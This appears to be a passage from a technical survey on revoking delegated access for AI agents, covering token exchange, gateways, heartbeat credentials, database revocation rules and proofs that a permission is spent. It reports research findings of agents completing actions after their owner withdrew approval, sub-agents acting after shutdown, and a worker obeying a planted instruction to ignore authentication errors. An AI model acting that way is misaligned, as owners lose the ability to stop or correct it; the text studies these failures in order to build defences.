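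This kind of access also makes a short revocation delay more serious. If the airline accepts the travel agent's token for 15 minutes after the homeowner revokes it, the agent can use that time to create a login that lasts for years. A token exchange is safer in this respect because the authorization server has already recorded the revocation and can refuse to issue a new token.

The simplest protection is to exclude creating credentials from the agent's scope. An agent that books flights doesn't need to add users. If it does, the airline could record which token created each login and remove those logins when it learns the token is no longer valid. It could at least give the logins the same expiry time as the token.

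Companies face a similar problem when they retire an agent. South advises them to delete its central identity, notify other organizations, remove it from every access list, and transfer or shut down whatever it owns. But removing the agent's name from a list won't remove a login it created under another name, so someone has to know the login exists. API Evangelist argues that a promise about revocation means little without a list of the gateways, services and delegated systems it covers. Revocation that misses only 1% of those systems still fails if that 1% handles payments.

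### Acting on someone else's behalf

The travel agent can also keep its token to itself, pass the sub-agent's requests, such as searches, to the hotel, and return the results. When the homeowner revokes the token, the sub-agent loses this access too, because it could reach the hotel only through the travel agent.

Revoking only the sub-agent's permission can leave it with indirect access. Suppose the sub-agent had its own token for reading the calendar, and the homeowner revokes that token after noticing odd requests. The sub-agent can ask the travel agent to look up the dates. The travel agent still has access, so the calendar server returns them, and its log shows only the travel agent.

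This is related to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permissions to do something the requester has no right to do. Bucci and colleagues give the example of a service that runs with Bob's permissions and writes its results to a file the user names. Alice is allowed to read Bob's billing log but not change it. If she names that log as the output file, the service overwrites it, because Bob has permission to change it.

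The travel agent could avoid this by using the sub-agent's credential for the sub-agent's requests, which would then fail after that credential is revoked. But the calendar server cannot enforce this, because a relayed request looks like any other request from the travel agent. Forbidding delegation doesn't help, and may make relaying more common. If the homeowner cannot trust the travel agent to stop helping the sub-agent, the safe choice is to revoke the travel agent's access as well.

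### Putting a switch between the agent and the tool

Relaying requests can also help the issuer. In some operating systems, a program gets access to a resource through a capability, a reference that both identifies the resource and gives permission to use it. In 1974, David Redell described a way to revoke capabilities. *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), by Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro, used it to rebut some people's belief that a capability can't be revoked because its holder can easily pass it on.

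The issuer hands out a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the resource, instead of a direct reference to the resource. The issuer keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. The holder can copy its reference and share it with anyone, but every copy leads to the same forwarder, so turning it off disables them all.

Forwarders can also form a chain. The travel agent could give the hotel sub-agent a forwarder that allows only searches and passes them to the travel agent's own forwarder. Turning off the sub-agent's forwarder would stop the sub-agent and anyone it had shared access with, while turning off the homeowner's forwarder would stop everyone.

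A gateway can apply the same idea to AI agents. It keeps the real calendar token and gives the travel agent a reference that works only at the gateway. When the agent sends a request with that reference, the gateway checks it, attaches the real token and forwards the request. PORTICO's handles and Portkey's virtual keys similarly withhold the underlying access or key from the agent or application. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an Internet-Draft, also wraps credentials so that agents never see the OAuth tokens, and combines this with token exchange, tokens tied to keys, and cascading revocation.

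The homeowner revokes the travel agent's access by disabling the reference at the gateway. The calendar server doesn't need to receive a notice or support revocation, and its token can stay valid for other agents. This makes gateways useful for older tools that accept only a permanent key.

Like PORTICO, a gateway works only if the agent has no other route to the tool. It also has to check the tool's replies. When an agent creates a login through it, the airline's reply may contain a password that works without the gateway. The gateway would have to block requests to create logins, or keep the password and give the agent another reference.

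Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons partly to avoid using an intermediary. An intermediary delays every request and uses bandwidth, and both sides have to trust it. A gateway also holds many people's credentials in one place, so a break-in is more serious, and an outage stops every agent that depends on it. Still, a company can update its own gateway more easily than it can persuade every airline and hotel to accept revocation notices.

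### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Another approach makes a sub-agent's access end unless its parent keeps renewing it. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents and then begins producing code with security flaws. The operator shuts down the assistant, but the sub-agents, which Deochake calls zombie agents, keep publishing the flawed code because their tokens last an hour.

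Under the proposed system, a parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, which states the current time period. The process works as follows:

1. The parent creates a key for each sub-agent and a credential that ties the sub-agent to the parent's heartbeats.
2. The parent sends out a new heartbeat every ten seconds.
3. When a sub-agent wants to use a tool, the tool's server sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs the number together with the latest heartbeat.
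4. The server checks both signatures, confirms that the heartbeat comes from the right parent and compares its age with the server's clock. It needs the parent's public key, but no connection to the parent or an authorization server.

If the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and no message has to reach the sub-agents or the tools. The longest time *W* that a sub-agent can continue is

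*W* ≤ *W*<sub>max</sub> + Δ*h* + ε

where *W*<sub>max</sub> is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ*h* is the time between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the clocks. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, a heartbeat every ten seconds and clocks that differ by at most a second, the limit is 41 seconds.

Deochake tested the system with agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. After the parent stopped, five workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the about 45 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. The paper's figure of "zero post-revocation tool calls" therefore applies only after the last heartbeat has become too old. In another test, a worker followed a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue, but the tools refused all ten of its attempts.

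The system also stopped a larger group, made up of one top agent and 48 others on three levels below it. All 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. For deeper levels, the server presumably has to check a heartbeat from each ancestor. The published procedure covers only the immediate parent, but Deochake notes that the number of signatures to check grows with depth.

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth by comparing a worst case of 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Against a 60-second token, the worst case would improve by only a third. A heartbeat is in effect a very short permission renewed by the parent instead of the authorization server. It is most useful where agents can reach their parent but not the authorization server, or where renewing thousands of tokens every minute would overload that server.

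The guarantee depends on the heartbeats stopping. If the homeowner withdraws the travel agent's permission at the authorization server but the travel agent keeps running, it can keep signing heartbeats. Secure hardware prevents theft of the agent's signing key, but may not prevent a compromised agent from using it. If an attacker does steal the key, someone has to tell every verifier to reject it, which again requires a connection. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes the system as providing cascading revocation under the same conditions on clocks and keys.

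Stopping one sub-agent while the others continue seems less secure. In Deochake's method, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that sub-agent. But the parent signs a single heartbeat for all its sub-agents, and nothing in it identifies the recipient. If another sub-agent forwards the heartbeat, the excluded one can combine it with its own key and pass every check. A separate heartbeat for each sub-agent would prevent this but create more work for the parent.

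Lost heartbeats can also stop agents that should continue. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, the tools wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. If heartbeats stop arriving altogether, all the sub-agents lose access within about 40 seconds, even though nobody has revoked anything. A parent can prepare heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection. The sub-agents can then keep working for that whole period, even if the operator shuts the parent down.

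### Is revocation across chains of agents unsolved?

South calls revocation "critical, and largely unsolved" where agents pass on tokens without contacting the issuer. The white paper finds that when a user revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to revoke the chain of tokens whose permissions the agents have narrowed offline.

This is too pessimistic for a service that issues and checks its own macaroons. The revocation only has to reach the verifier, which can then refuse every descendant by deleting one key. This works even for tokens made offline, as long as the verifier is online when someone uses them. Biscuit's identifiers let the verifier refuse a link in the middle of the chain and all its descendants. Refusing the original token also stops exact copies and relayed requests.

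The verdict fits better where tokens pass between organizations. A hotel in another country may accept a Biscuit after checking it with a public key, even if it has no arrangement for receiving revocations. South points to the Shared Signals Framework and to OpenID Provider Commands, which let a sign-in provider directly instruct a service to end a user's access. These mechanisms could deliver revocations to organizations that support them. An offline verifier cannot receive revocations, so a heartbeat or a short expiry can limit the delay but not remove it.

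South also led a 2025 position paper which argued that agents need authenticated delegation, with credentials that extend OAuth and OpenID Connect to identify the agent separately from its user. Those credentials would help the homeowner work out whose access to withdraw, but, as Deochake observes, revoking that access still requires contact with the authorization server.

As a fallback, South recommends limiting the number of operations, like the call budgets described earlier. A calendar server that receives every request can keep one count for the whole chain under the original token's identifier. Verifiers that can't communicate with each other have no shared count, so each would allow the full budget.

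Revoking separate tokens issued through an exchange is more a record-keeping problem than a cryptographic one, since the authorization server had the information it needed when it issued them. Logins that an agent creates at a tool are harder to revoke, and improving the original token won't affect them. The airline has to link the login to the agent when the agent creates it, because there may be nothing to connect them afterwards.

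## Deciding which sub-agents lose access

Even if a revocation could reach every sub-agent, however the travel agent had passed on its access, someone would still have to decide which sub-agents should lose access. The same question arises when two housemates, Ana and Ben, each send the same cleaner a virtual key and Ana then withdraws hers. If either housemate may invite people in, the cleaner can still come, because Ben's invitation never depended on Ana's. If both must agree, the cleaner should stay out. If Ana withdrew her key because money went missing, Ben may want to reconsider too.

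Database users have the same problem. In an example from Embarcadero's *Grant Authority Implications*, Galena and Sudhanshu each let Spinoza add rows to a table. Galena later revokes her grant and believes that Spinoza has lost the permission, but Spinoza can still add rows because of Sudhanshu's grant. According to Vertica's *Privilege ownership chains*, a user who got a permission from several people loses it only when each of them has revoked it, although a superuser can also revoke what the table's owner granted. A lock app could help Ana avoid the same mistake by showing her that another key still works, but this would reveal information about Ben's guests.

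### Undoing a grant as if it had never happened

The classic rule comes from Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*. They designed it for System R, an IBM database in which the creator of a table could share it with other users and let them share it further. If users make the grants *G*<sub>1</sub>, …, *G*<sub>*n*</sub> and someone then revokes *G*<sub>*i*</sub>, the system's records should look exactly as they would after

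*G*<sub>1</sub>, …, *G*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *G*<sub>*i*+1</sub>, …, *G*<sub>*n*</sub>

Revoking a grant leaves permissions as they would be if the grant had never been made. If Ana gives the travel agent access to a household calendar and the agent passes it on to a hotel sub-agent, revoking Ana's grant removes both agents' access, because without her grant the travel agent would have had no access to pass on. If Ben has independently given the travel agent the same access, the travel agent keeps it. The rule applies to each permission separately. If Ana and Ben both let the agent read the calendar but only Ana lets it add events, revoking her grants ends only the agent's ability to add events.

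Two agents can sponsor each other, so checking only whether an agent has another sponsor can leave both with access after a revocation. Suppose Ana authorizes the travel agent at 9:00, the travel agent authorizes the hotel sub-agent at 9:10, and the sub-agent grants the same access back at 9:20. When Ana revokes her grant, each agent still has a permission from the other. Griffiths and Wade prevent this by recording the time of each grant and keeping a grant only if the giver still has a permission it received before making that grant. The travel agent's remaining permission dates from 9:20, so it cannot support the grant made at 9:10. The sub-agent loses its access, and the travel agent then loses the access it received at 9:20.

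Depending on the order of grants, an agent can also keep a permission that its sub-agent loses. In one of their examples, B gives user X permission to delete rows at time 20, X gives it to Y at time 25, and C gives it to X again at time 30. When B revokes its grant, X can still delete rows because of C's grant, but Y cannot, because X gave Y the permission before C's grant.

The original design recorded only the earliest grant when one user gave another the same permission twice. In 1978, the computer scientist Ronald Fagin showed that this could deny people access they should have. Suppose the travel agent authorizes the hotel sub-agent at 9:10, Ben authorizes the travel agent at 9:20, and the travel agent authorizes the sub-agent again at 9:30. The original system ignores the 9:30 grant as a duplicate. When Ana revokes her grant, the system finds only the 9:10 grant, which is older than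 Ben's, and cuts the sub-agent off. Fagin's version keeps both grants, so the sub-agent retains access through the later one. He proved that this modified mechanism was correct. Keeping duplicates need not make revocation harder for the issuer. Purdue University's *The Griffith-Wade Scheme* notes that a single revocation cancels every repeat of the same grant.

### When a cascade does too much damage

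Removing everything that depended on a grant can disrupt work that nobody objects to. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of an employee who changes jobs and no longer needs some old permissions. Colleagues may still depend on permissions that the employee passed on. A cascade would delete those too, and someone would have to reissue them. The paper therefore proposes a second kind of revocation that leaves the colleagues' access in place. A homeowner who replaces one travel agent with a newer one might likewise want the hotel search to continue.

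*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies the possible rules by three choices with two options each, which gives eight kinds of revocation. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini) explains and criticizes these choices.

| Choice | Options | What happens if Ana revokes the travel agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local or global | A local revocation removes only the travel agent. A global one also removes the sub-agents it authorized. |
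| Dominance | Weak or strong | A weak revocation leaves permissions from other sponsors. A strong one also removes permissions from sponsors whose own authority came from Ana. |
| Resilience | Delete or negative | After a deletion, another sponsor can grant the access again. A negative authorization blocks the travel agent until Ana lifts it. |

Even a strong revocation would not let Ana cancel Ben's invitation to the cleaner, because Ben's right to invite people does not come from Ana. If Ana had given a houseguest that right, a strong revocation would cancel an invitation the houseguest had made.

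To keep the hotel sub-agent working after a local revocation, the system may have to give it a new permission directly from Ana. Ana then becomes the sponsor of a program she may never have heard of.

Cramer and Casini found that some of these rules give different results depending on which of two unrelated actions comes first. Suppose Ana has authorized both the travel agent and the hotel agent. She is about to delete the travel agent's access with a strong global revocation, and the travel agent is about to authorize the hotel agent too. If Ana acts first, the hotel agent keeps the access she gave it, but if the travel agent acts first, the hotel agent loses even Ana's grant. Nobody else had authorized the travel agent, so a strong revocation should have had the same effect as a weak one. Such a coincidence would be rare between people, but agents that delegate many times a minute would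 run into it more often, and the owner couldn't predict the outcome.

### Following the routes that remain

*VERA*, an August 2026 scheme for workflows that cross organizations, uses a graph to determine which sub-agents lose access. Each person or agent is a point, and each delegation is an arrow from the one who grants access to the one who receives it. The graph starts from one or more roots, sources of authority that every verifier already trusts, such as the homeowner. An agent has access if at least one unbroken route of arrows leads to it from a root.

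If *G* is the graph and *e* is the withdrawn link, the agents that should lose access are

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents with a route from a root, *G* \ {*e*} is the graph without the withdrawn link *e*, and the backslash means "except". So *T* contains every agent that had a route before the withdrawal and has none afterwards, because all its routes used that link.

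Two small graphs show how simpler rules go wrong. In the first, a homeowner authorizes a travel agent and a budget agent. Both authorize the same hotel agent, which in turn authorizes a price checker:

homeowner → travel agent → hotel agent → price checker

homeowner → budget agent → hotel agent

In the second, a company's travel agent authorizes its hotel agent, which authorizes a booking agent run by a hotel chain:

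company → travel agent → hotel agent → hotel chain's booking agent

In both cases, the travel agent's link to the hotel agent ends.

| | Shared hotel agent | Chain into another organization |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a route before | Travel, budget, hotel, price checker | Travel, hotel, booking |
| Agents with a route after | The same four | Travel |
| Agents that should lose access | None | Hotel, booking |
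| Simpler rule | Remove the hotel agent and everything below it | Remove agents below the link, but only within the company |
| What the simpler rule removes | Hotel, price checker | Hotel |
| Error | Two agents too many | One agent too few |

Removing too much access interrupts legitimate work, and the budget agent may fail without anyone knowing why. The booking agent, however, keeps access that nobody still authorizes if too little is removed. The company may be unable to correct this alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, explains that an organization can act on every agent in a system when it governs them all, but not once other organizations' agents join. The hotel chain therefore has to know that the link was withdrawn and apply the same rule.

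VERA's rule ignores when agents made their grants, so its result sometimes differs from the database rule's. In Fagin's situation, the hotel sub-agent would keep its access even without the second grant at 9:30, because there is still a route from Ben through the travel agent. Griffiths and Wade's rule would remove that access, because the travel agent had only Ana's authority when it made the 9:10 grant. VERA's result is easier to predict from the current graph, but the database rule is better for an owner who wants to undo everything a mistaken grant made possible.

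### Two withdrawals at once

Suppose the travel agent and the budget agent withdraw their links to the shared hotel agent at the same moment. The hotel agent and the price checker should both lose access, because no route leads to them any longer. But a system that checks each withdrawal separately and combines the results will remove neither, because in each check the other link still provides a route.

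The system gets the correct result if it removes all the withdrawn links before looking for routes. It can also handle the withdrawals one at a time, as long as it updates the graph between them. The error occurs only when it calculates both answers from the old graph, which can easily happen if two servers handle the requests at once.

*VERA* tested this on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each, with 39,991 combinations of two to four withdrawn links. Combining the separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases and never missed more than five. Random graphs cannot show how often this would happen in practice, but the situations that cause it are serious, such as a stolen key that forces an operator to cancel several delegations at once.

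### What the system has to remember

A list of who has access now is not enough to apply any of these rules. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export before its organization revokes the grant to its manager agent. If the agent's permission came only through the manager, the system must refuse the export. If the organization had also authorized the agent directly, the export may go ahead. Before the revocation, the two situations look identical in a list of current permissions, and even in a complete list of who can reach whom through delegation.

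The number of situations that look the same grows quickly. Choi and colleagues imagine a chain in which the owner authorizes agent 1, agent 1 authorizes agent 2, and so on up to agent *N*. Anyone earlier in the chain may also have authorized someone further along directly. These shortcuts don't change who can reach whom, but each can decide who keeps access after a later revocation. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, so there are at least

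2<sup>*N*(*N*−1)/2</sup>

different histories with the same current access. With ten agents, that is 2<sup>45</sup>, or about 35 trillion. The storage required is tiny, because the system needs only 45 yes-or-no entries to tell them apart, but it has to have kept those entries from the start.

An agent's own summary of events is a poor substitute for that record. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of histories that called for opposite decisions, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. With a short extract of the events, the models got between zero and two of 16 pairs right. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, they got 15 or 16. The short extracts often left out the facts that mattered. In a related test with GPT-5.6, the summaries for the two histories in each pair were identical, so the model could only have got both right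 by luck. Missing information doesn't explain every error, because models sometimes answered wrongly even when their notes contained what they needed.

Some designs simplify the record by giving each permission a single parent. In Nelson's draft, for instance, a sub-agent's delegation receipt identifies one parent receipt. The travel agent and the budget agent can still share a hotel agent if each issues it a receipt, and revoking one receipt doesn't cancel the hotel agent's other permissions. A system that allows each agent only one sponsor cannot support this sharing because it has nowhere to record a second sponsor.

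### Checking the answer from another organization

A hotel chain may not want to rely on a travel company's claim about which agents have lost access, and the company may not want to disclose its whole delegation graph. VERA therefore has the company send a proof with its answer. The verifier checks four things:

1. Every delegation and revocation has a valid signature from the organization responsible for it.
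2. Each agent that keeps its access has at least one complete route from a root, with no revoked links.
3. Each agent that loses its access has a signed list of every delegation it accepted, and any that remain come only from other agents that are losing access.
4. Together, the two groups match a signed list of all the agents that had access before.

The third check stops the company from hiding the budget agent's delegation, which would make the hotel agent appear to have no sponsor. The fourth stops it from leaving out an agent. In a test, the verifier rejected all 40 proofs that concealed a surviving sponsor.

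For a graph of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about two milliseconds and checking the proof took just under half a second, mostly to verify signatures. A verifier does this once for each revocation and stores the result, so the check doesn't slow down every tool call. The privacy benefit is modest, since a proof was about two-thirds the size of the full graph. The answer is also correct only for revocations that have reached the verifier, so this method doesn't remove delays in delivering them.

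### How often would a simple cascade be wrong?

*VERA*'s main test used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. It ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one sponsor. In eight, agents from different organizations shared an agent.

The researchers then withdrew 1,960 links, one at a time, and compared several rules with the formula:

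| Rule | Share of withdrawals with the right answer | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent and everything below it | 35.7% | Cuts off agents with another sponsor |
| Cascade only within one organization | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed into another organization |
| Recheck every agent against the complete graph | 100% | None, but the verifier needs the complete graph |

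In 320 of the withdrawals, the agent at the end of the link had another sponsor. VERA kept all 320 agents working, and the simple cascade cut them all off. This follows from the definitions, because the researchers selected cases with a surviving sponsor and the simple cascade does not check for one. The result confirms that the software applies the rule correctly to real framework output.

It does not show how common the problem is. The researchers designed the 25 workloads, and the 20 repetitions of each were deterministic, so they add little information. Averaged over the 25 workloads, the simple cascade removed too much for 46.9% of links, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 29.3% to 64.8%. The researchers also examined the code of 28 applications that other developers had built with LangGraph. Of the 47 graphs they extracted, 31 contained a point with more than one incoming arrow.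 This suggests that shared agents are not rare, although an arrow may show only the order of steps, and none of the graphs recorded anyone withdrawing a permission. Most also contained loops, so the researchers could compare the cascade rules on only 18 of them.

### When one remaining sponsor is not enough

All of these results assume that any one sponsor can authorize an agent. That suits a shared hotel search, but not a joint-account payment that both Ana and Ben must approve. If Ana withdraws her approval, the payment agent still has a route from Ben, so VERA's formula would let it continue. *VERA* acknowledges that permissions requiring approval from every sponsor, or from a minimum number of them, need a different formula.

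*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* offers a more general method. For each agent, the system lists the smallest sets of sponsors that can authorize it. If Ana withdraws, the system crosses out every set that includes her, and the agent may continue only if at least one set remains.

| Rule | Sufficient sets | After Ana withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Either housemate | {Ana}, {Ben} | {Ben} remains, so the agent may continue |
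| Both housemates | {Ana, Ben} | No set remains, so the agent must stop |
| Any two of three | {Ana, Ben}, {Ana, Carla}, {Ben, Carla} | {Ben, Carla} remains, so the agent may continue |

The system records which set of sponsors the agent is relying on. If that set included Ana, the agent can switch to the remaining sponsors only after the system makes a new authorization decision under a set without her. The switch covers only the operation already in progress, so the agent cannot use it to take on something larger, and a sub-agent doesn't inherit it from its parent. Without these limits, a task that only Ana had approved could continue under Ben's name just because Ben sponsored the same agent for something else.

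Ana may also want her withdrawal to remove everything that came through her, even if someone else has since become a sponsor. Griffiths and Wade recognized this problem in 1976. Under their ordinary rule, a grant from Ben can preserve access for a sub-agent that Ana meant to shut out, and Ana cannot predict this because she cannot see what Ben has granted. They addressed this with an optional label. If Ana labels her grant to the travel agent and the agent passes the permission on under the same label, revoking Ana's grant also removes the sub-agent's permission, even if the travel agent still has access from Ben. A macaroon works similarly, because it carries its ancestry and fails when the original does. The travel agent can still use Ben's permission to authorize the sub-agent again, but it must do so deliberately.

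### Withdrawals for misconduct

The reason for withdrawing access can change who should lose it. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues contrast an employee who moves to another position with one who has abused their rights. It makes sense to keep the permissions the first employee passed on and delete those the second passed on. If Ana drops the hotel agent because her trip is over, Ben's searches should continue. If she drops it because it followed a planted instruction and leaked her calendar, Ben's data is at risk too, and his earlier approval is weak evidence that he would still trust the agent.

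VERA's formula takes only the withdrawn link as input, so it gives the same answer in both cases. A separate instruction, called a negative authorization, could handle misconduct. In the model that Bertino and colleagues propose, this block overrides all of the user's permissions, whoever granted them, including any granted later. It doesn't delete them, so if the accusation proves false, lifting the block restores them at once, whereas after a cascade someone would have to reissue them one by one. This makes a block suitable for suspending an agent during an investigation.

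A block also gives whoever can issue it a great deal of power. If Ana can block any agent, she can shut down Ben's work, and an attacker who takes over an agent with the same power could shut down everyone's. Cramer and Casini describe a user who deletes someone else's access and later turns out to be untrustworthy. Taking away that user's power doesn't restore the access, because the deletion left no record. In their own framework, a revocation that overrides other sponsors is always a block, which stops working if its issuer loses the right to impose it.

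A more limited policy lets people override only those whose authority came from them. A homeowner could then block an agent that the travel agent had authorized, but Ana could not overrule Ben. Because Ana and Ben are equal owners, the practical choice may be to suspend the agent briefly, tell Ben why and ask him to confirm his approval. The revocation notices that servers already exchange can include a reason.

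Blocks also make it harder to work out who has access. A safe system must refuse an agent if every chain of delegations leading to it includes someone who has blocked it. Cramer and colleagues found that two earlier definitions could let such an agent in. They also proved that, under the safe definition with priority for earlier grantors, deciding whether an agent has access is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays efficient in every case as the problem grows. The difficulty disappears if the system limits the length of delegation chains, or if everyone belongs to a strict hierarchy with one superior each. A strict hierarchy would rule out sponsors of equal standing like Ana and Ben. A length limit probably wouldn't restrict the travel agent much, since its chain from homeowner to hotel sub-agent to helper has only three links.

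## What revocation cannot take back

Suppose the homeowner revokes the travel agent's token at 14:00, and the revocation immediately reaches every server and stops every sub-agent that should lose access. At 14:05 the airline still issues a ticket, because the agent had placed the booking in the airline's queue before 14:00. That night, a job the agent had scheduled on a booking site finds a cheaper room and changes the reservation. The hotel still has the homeowner's passport number, which the agent sent at 13:30.

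The revocation worked as intended by ending the agent's permission to make new requests. Stopping work that a service has already accepted and undoing the results are separate tasks.

| What remains | Why revoking the token doesn't end it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The queued booking | The airline checked the token when it accepted the booking | Another check just before the airline issues the ticket |
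| The scheduled job | The booking site runs the job from its own records | The site removes the job or refuses its actions |
| The passport number | The hotel has its own copy | The hotel deletes every copy, including any it has passed on |

A door lock has the same limits. If the homeowner deletes the cleaner's key, the cleaner can't open the door again, but deleting the key doesn't remove a cleaner who is already inside or repair a vase the cleaner has broken.

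### Why a stopped agent may still have work under way

Most agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, include a way to cancel a run. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six of them with small programs that used no language model, so any failure came from the framework. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, usually because a tool was running on a separate thread that the framework could not interrupt.

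Pausing for approval was also unreliable. Five of the frameworks could ask a person before taking an action, but in all five, another action running in parallel could go ahead while the person was deciding. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models on unmodified frameworks. The tasks in those runs were likely to cause it, and in more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time.

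These failures happened within a single program. A task that has spread to other companies' servers is harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Zhu and Wang, describes an agent that has queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. The operator gets a receipt for the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. But a remote worker can still act on the queued message and complete the reservation.

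| Signal | What it proves | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation receipt | The service received the request or tried to cancel | Work under way, sub-tasks and messages already passed on |
| Revoked token | The issuer has withdrawn that token | Tokens derived from it, stored decisions and work accepted earlier |
| Ended process | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and other credentials |

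Having all three signals doesn't help, because the same waiting message is consistent with each of them. Zhu and Wang note that the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, both treat cancellation as a request that may fail. This is reasonable, since a service can't guarantee that it will stop a payment it has already sent, but it means a receipt doesn't show that the work has stopped.

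### Proving that a permission is spent

Zhu and Wang propose a way to prove that one particular permission can cause no further actions. They call this state quiescence. In the travel example, the root permission is the homeowner's original grant, and the procedure would work like this:

1. The authorization server closes the root permission to new grants. From then on, nobody can use it to issue, delegate or enlarge another permission. In the same step, the server fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent between them.
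2. Each tool sets up a barrier, a point in its own log after which it refuses any action that relies on the closed permission. It gives a signed receipt for each relevant action it accepted before the barrier.
3. The services account for every message in transit. Each message has a unique identifier and must have exactly one outcome: a listed service accepted it, a barrier stopped it, or it expired.
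4. A verifier reports that the permission is finished, not finished or unknown. "Not finished" means that it has found something still active, and "unknown" means that evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns "unknown" into "finished" without new evidence.

Closing the root permission doesn't stop actions that the agent could already take. If the authorization server closes the permission at 14:00:00 and the airline sets up its barrier at 14:00:20, a booking that the airline accepts at 14:00:10 stands. The airline compares the booking only with the barrier in its own log, so the result doesn't depend on whether its clock agrees with the server's. The homeowner learns from the receipt that the booking went through.

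Checking each service separately could miss a message between two of them. A booking site might report that it has nothing to send just before it sends a message, and the hotel might report that it has received nothing just before the message arrives. Both reports would be true when made. The procedure therefore requires

*S* = *T* = *A*

where *T* is the list of messages fixed in step 1, *S* is the list that the senders report, and *A* is the list of messages with a confirmed outcome. The lists have to match message by message, because a lost message and a duplicate could otherwise cancel out in the total. An agent with a second sponsor can continue, but only after switching to a permission that doesn't depend on the closed one.

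Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases. In seven of them, a worker had already scheduled an action when the operator tried to stop it:

| What the operator did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | It went through both times |
| Closed the root permission but set up no barrier | 1 | It went through |
| Closed the root permission and set up a barrier | 2 | The barrier stopped it both times |
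| Did both, then restarted the system | 1 | The barrier stopped it |
| Did both while another process had outdated records | 1 | The barrier stopped it |

Closing the permission was not enough without the barrier. All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker agreed with every result. The checker also rejected all 44 deliberately altered records. However, the tests used a local simulation with harmless actions and no outside companies, so they don't show that an airline or hotel would be able or willing to run the procedure.

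In two of the cases, a service offered no usable information or had no barrier, and the verifier correctly reported "unknown". Nobody can certify that a permission is spent if the service can't be queried or blocked, has no time limit to rely on, and gives no proof that work has ended. The homeowner couldn't tell a hotel with a booking still waiting from a hotel with none. Better software on the homeowner's side can't solve this, although calling the hotel might.

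A "finished" result means only that the closed permission can't cause another action at any of the listed services. The airline may not have refunded the ticket, and the hotel may still have the passport number. If the list leaves out the booking site with the scheduled job, the certificate doesn't cover that job.

### Checking permission when the action takes effect

An agent often sends a request some time after reading the approval for it. Suppose the travel agent sees at 13:58 that the homeowner has approved a room, the homeowner withdraws the approval at 14:00, and the agent sends the booking at 14:01. If the hotel checks only that the room is still free at the same price, it will accept the booking. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that a service should check the approval when it commits an action, meaning makes the change permanent.

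The paper tested whether agents notice such a change on their own. Five models worked through 18 tasks on test services and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Each model faced 36 such events with no signal, 36 with a notice, and 36 with a tool for checking the current status.

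| Model | Unauthorized completions with no signal | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some runs. Without a signal, the agents often had no way to know that anything had changed. But in 14 of the 36 cases, their ordinary tools could have revealed the change, and GPT still went ahead in eight of those and Gemma in 13. The status tool helped GPT most because GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, much more often than the other models did.

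A notice works well for the stronger models, but it can't help if the approval ends after the agent has sent its request. In another test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs while the owner, without telling them, withdrew permission to publish the fixes to the live version. A server that didn't check permission published all 12 fixes, while one that checked permission in the same step as publication published none. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent then published to a test version for which it had separate permission. The fixes passed their tests even when the agent had no permission to publish them, so measuring only task success would have missed the problem.

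The server has to check more than whether an approval exists. Santos-Grueiro lists five conditions:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it depended on haven't changed.
- Any earlier steps are complete.
- The request matches exactly what the owner approved.
- Nobody has cancelled this part of the work.

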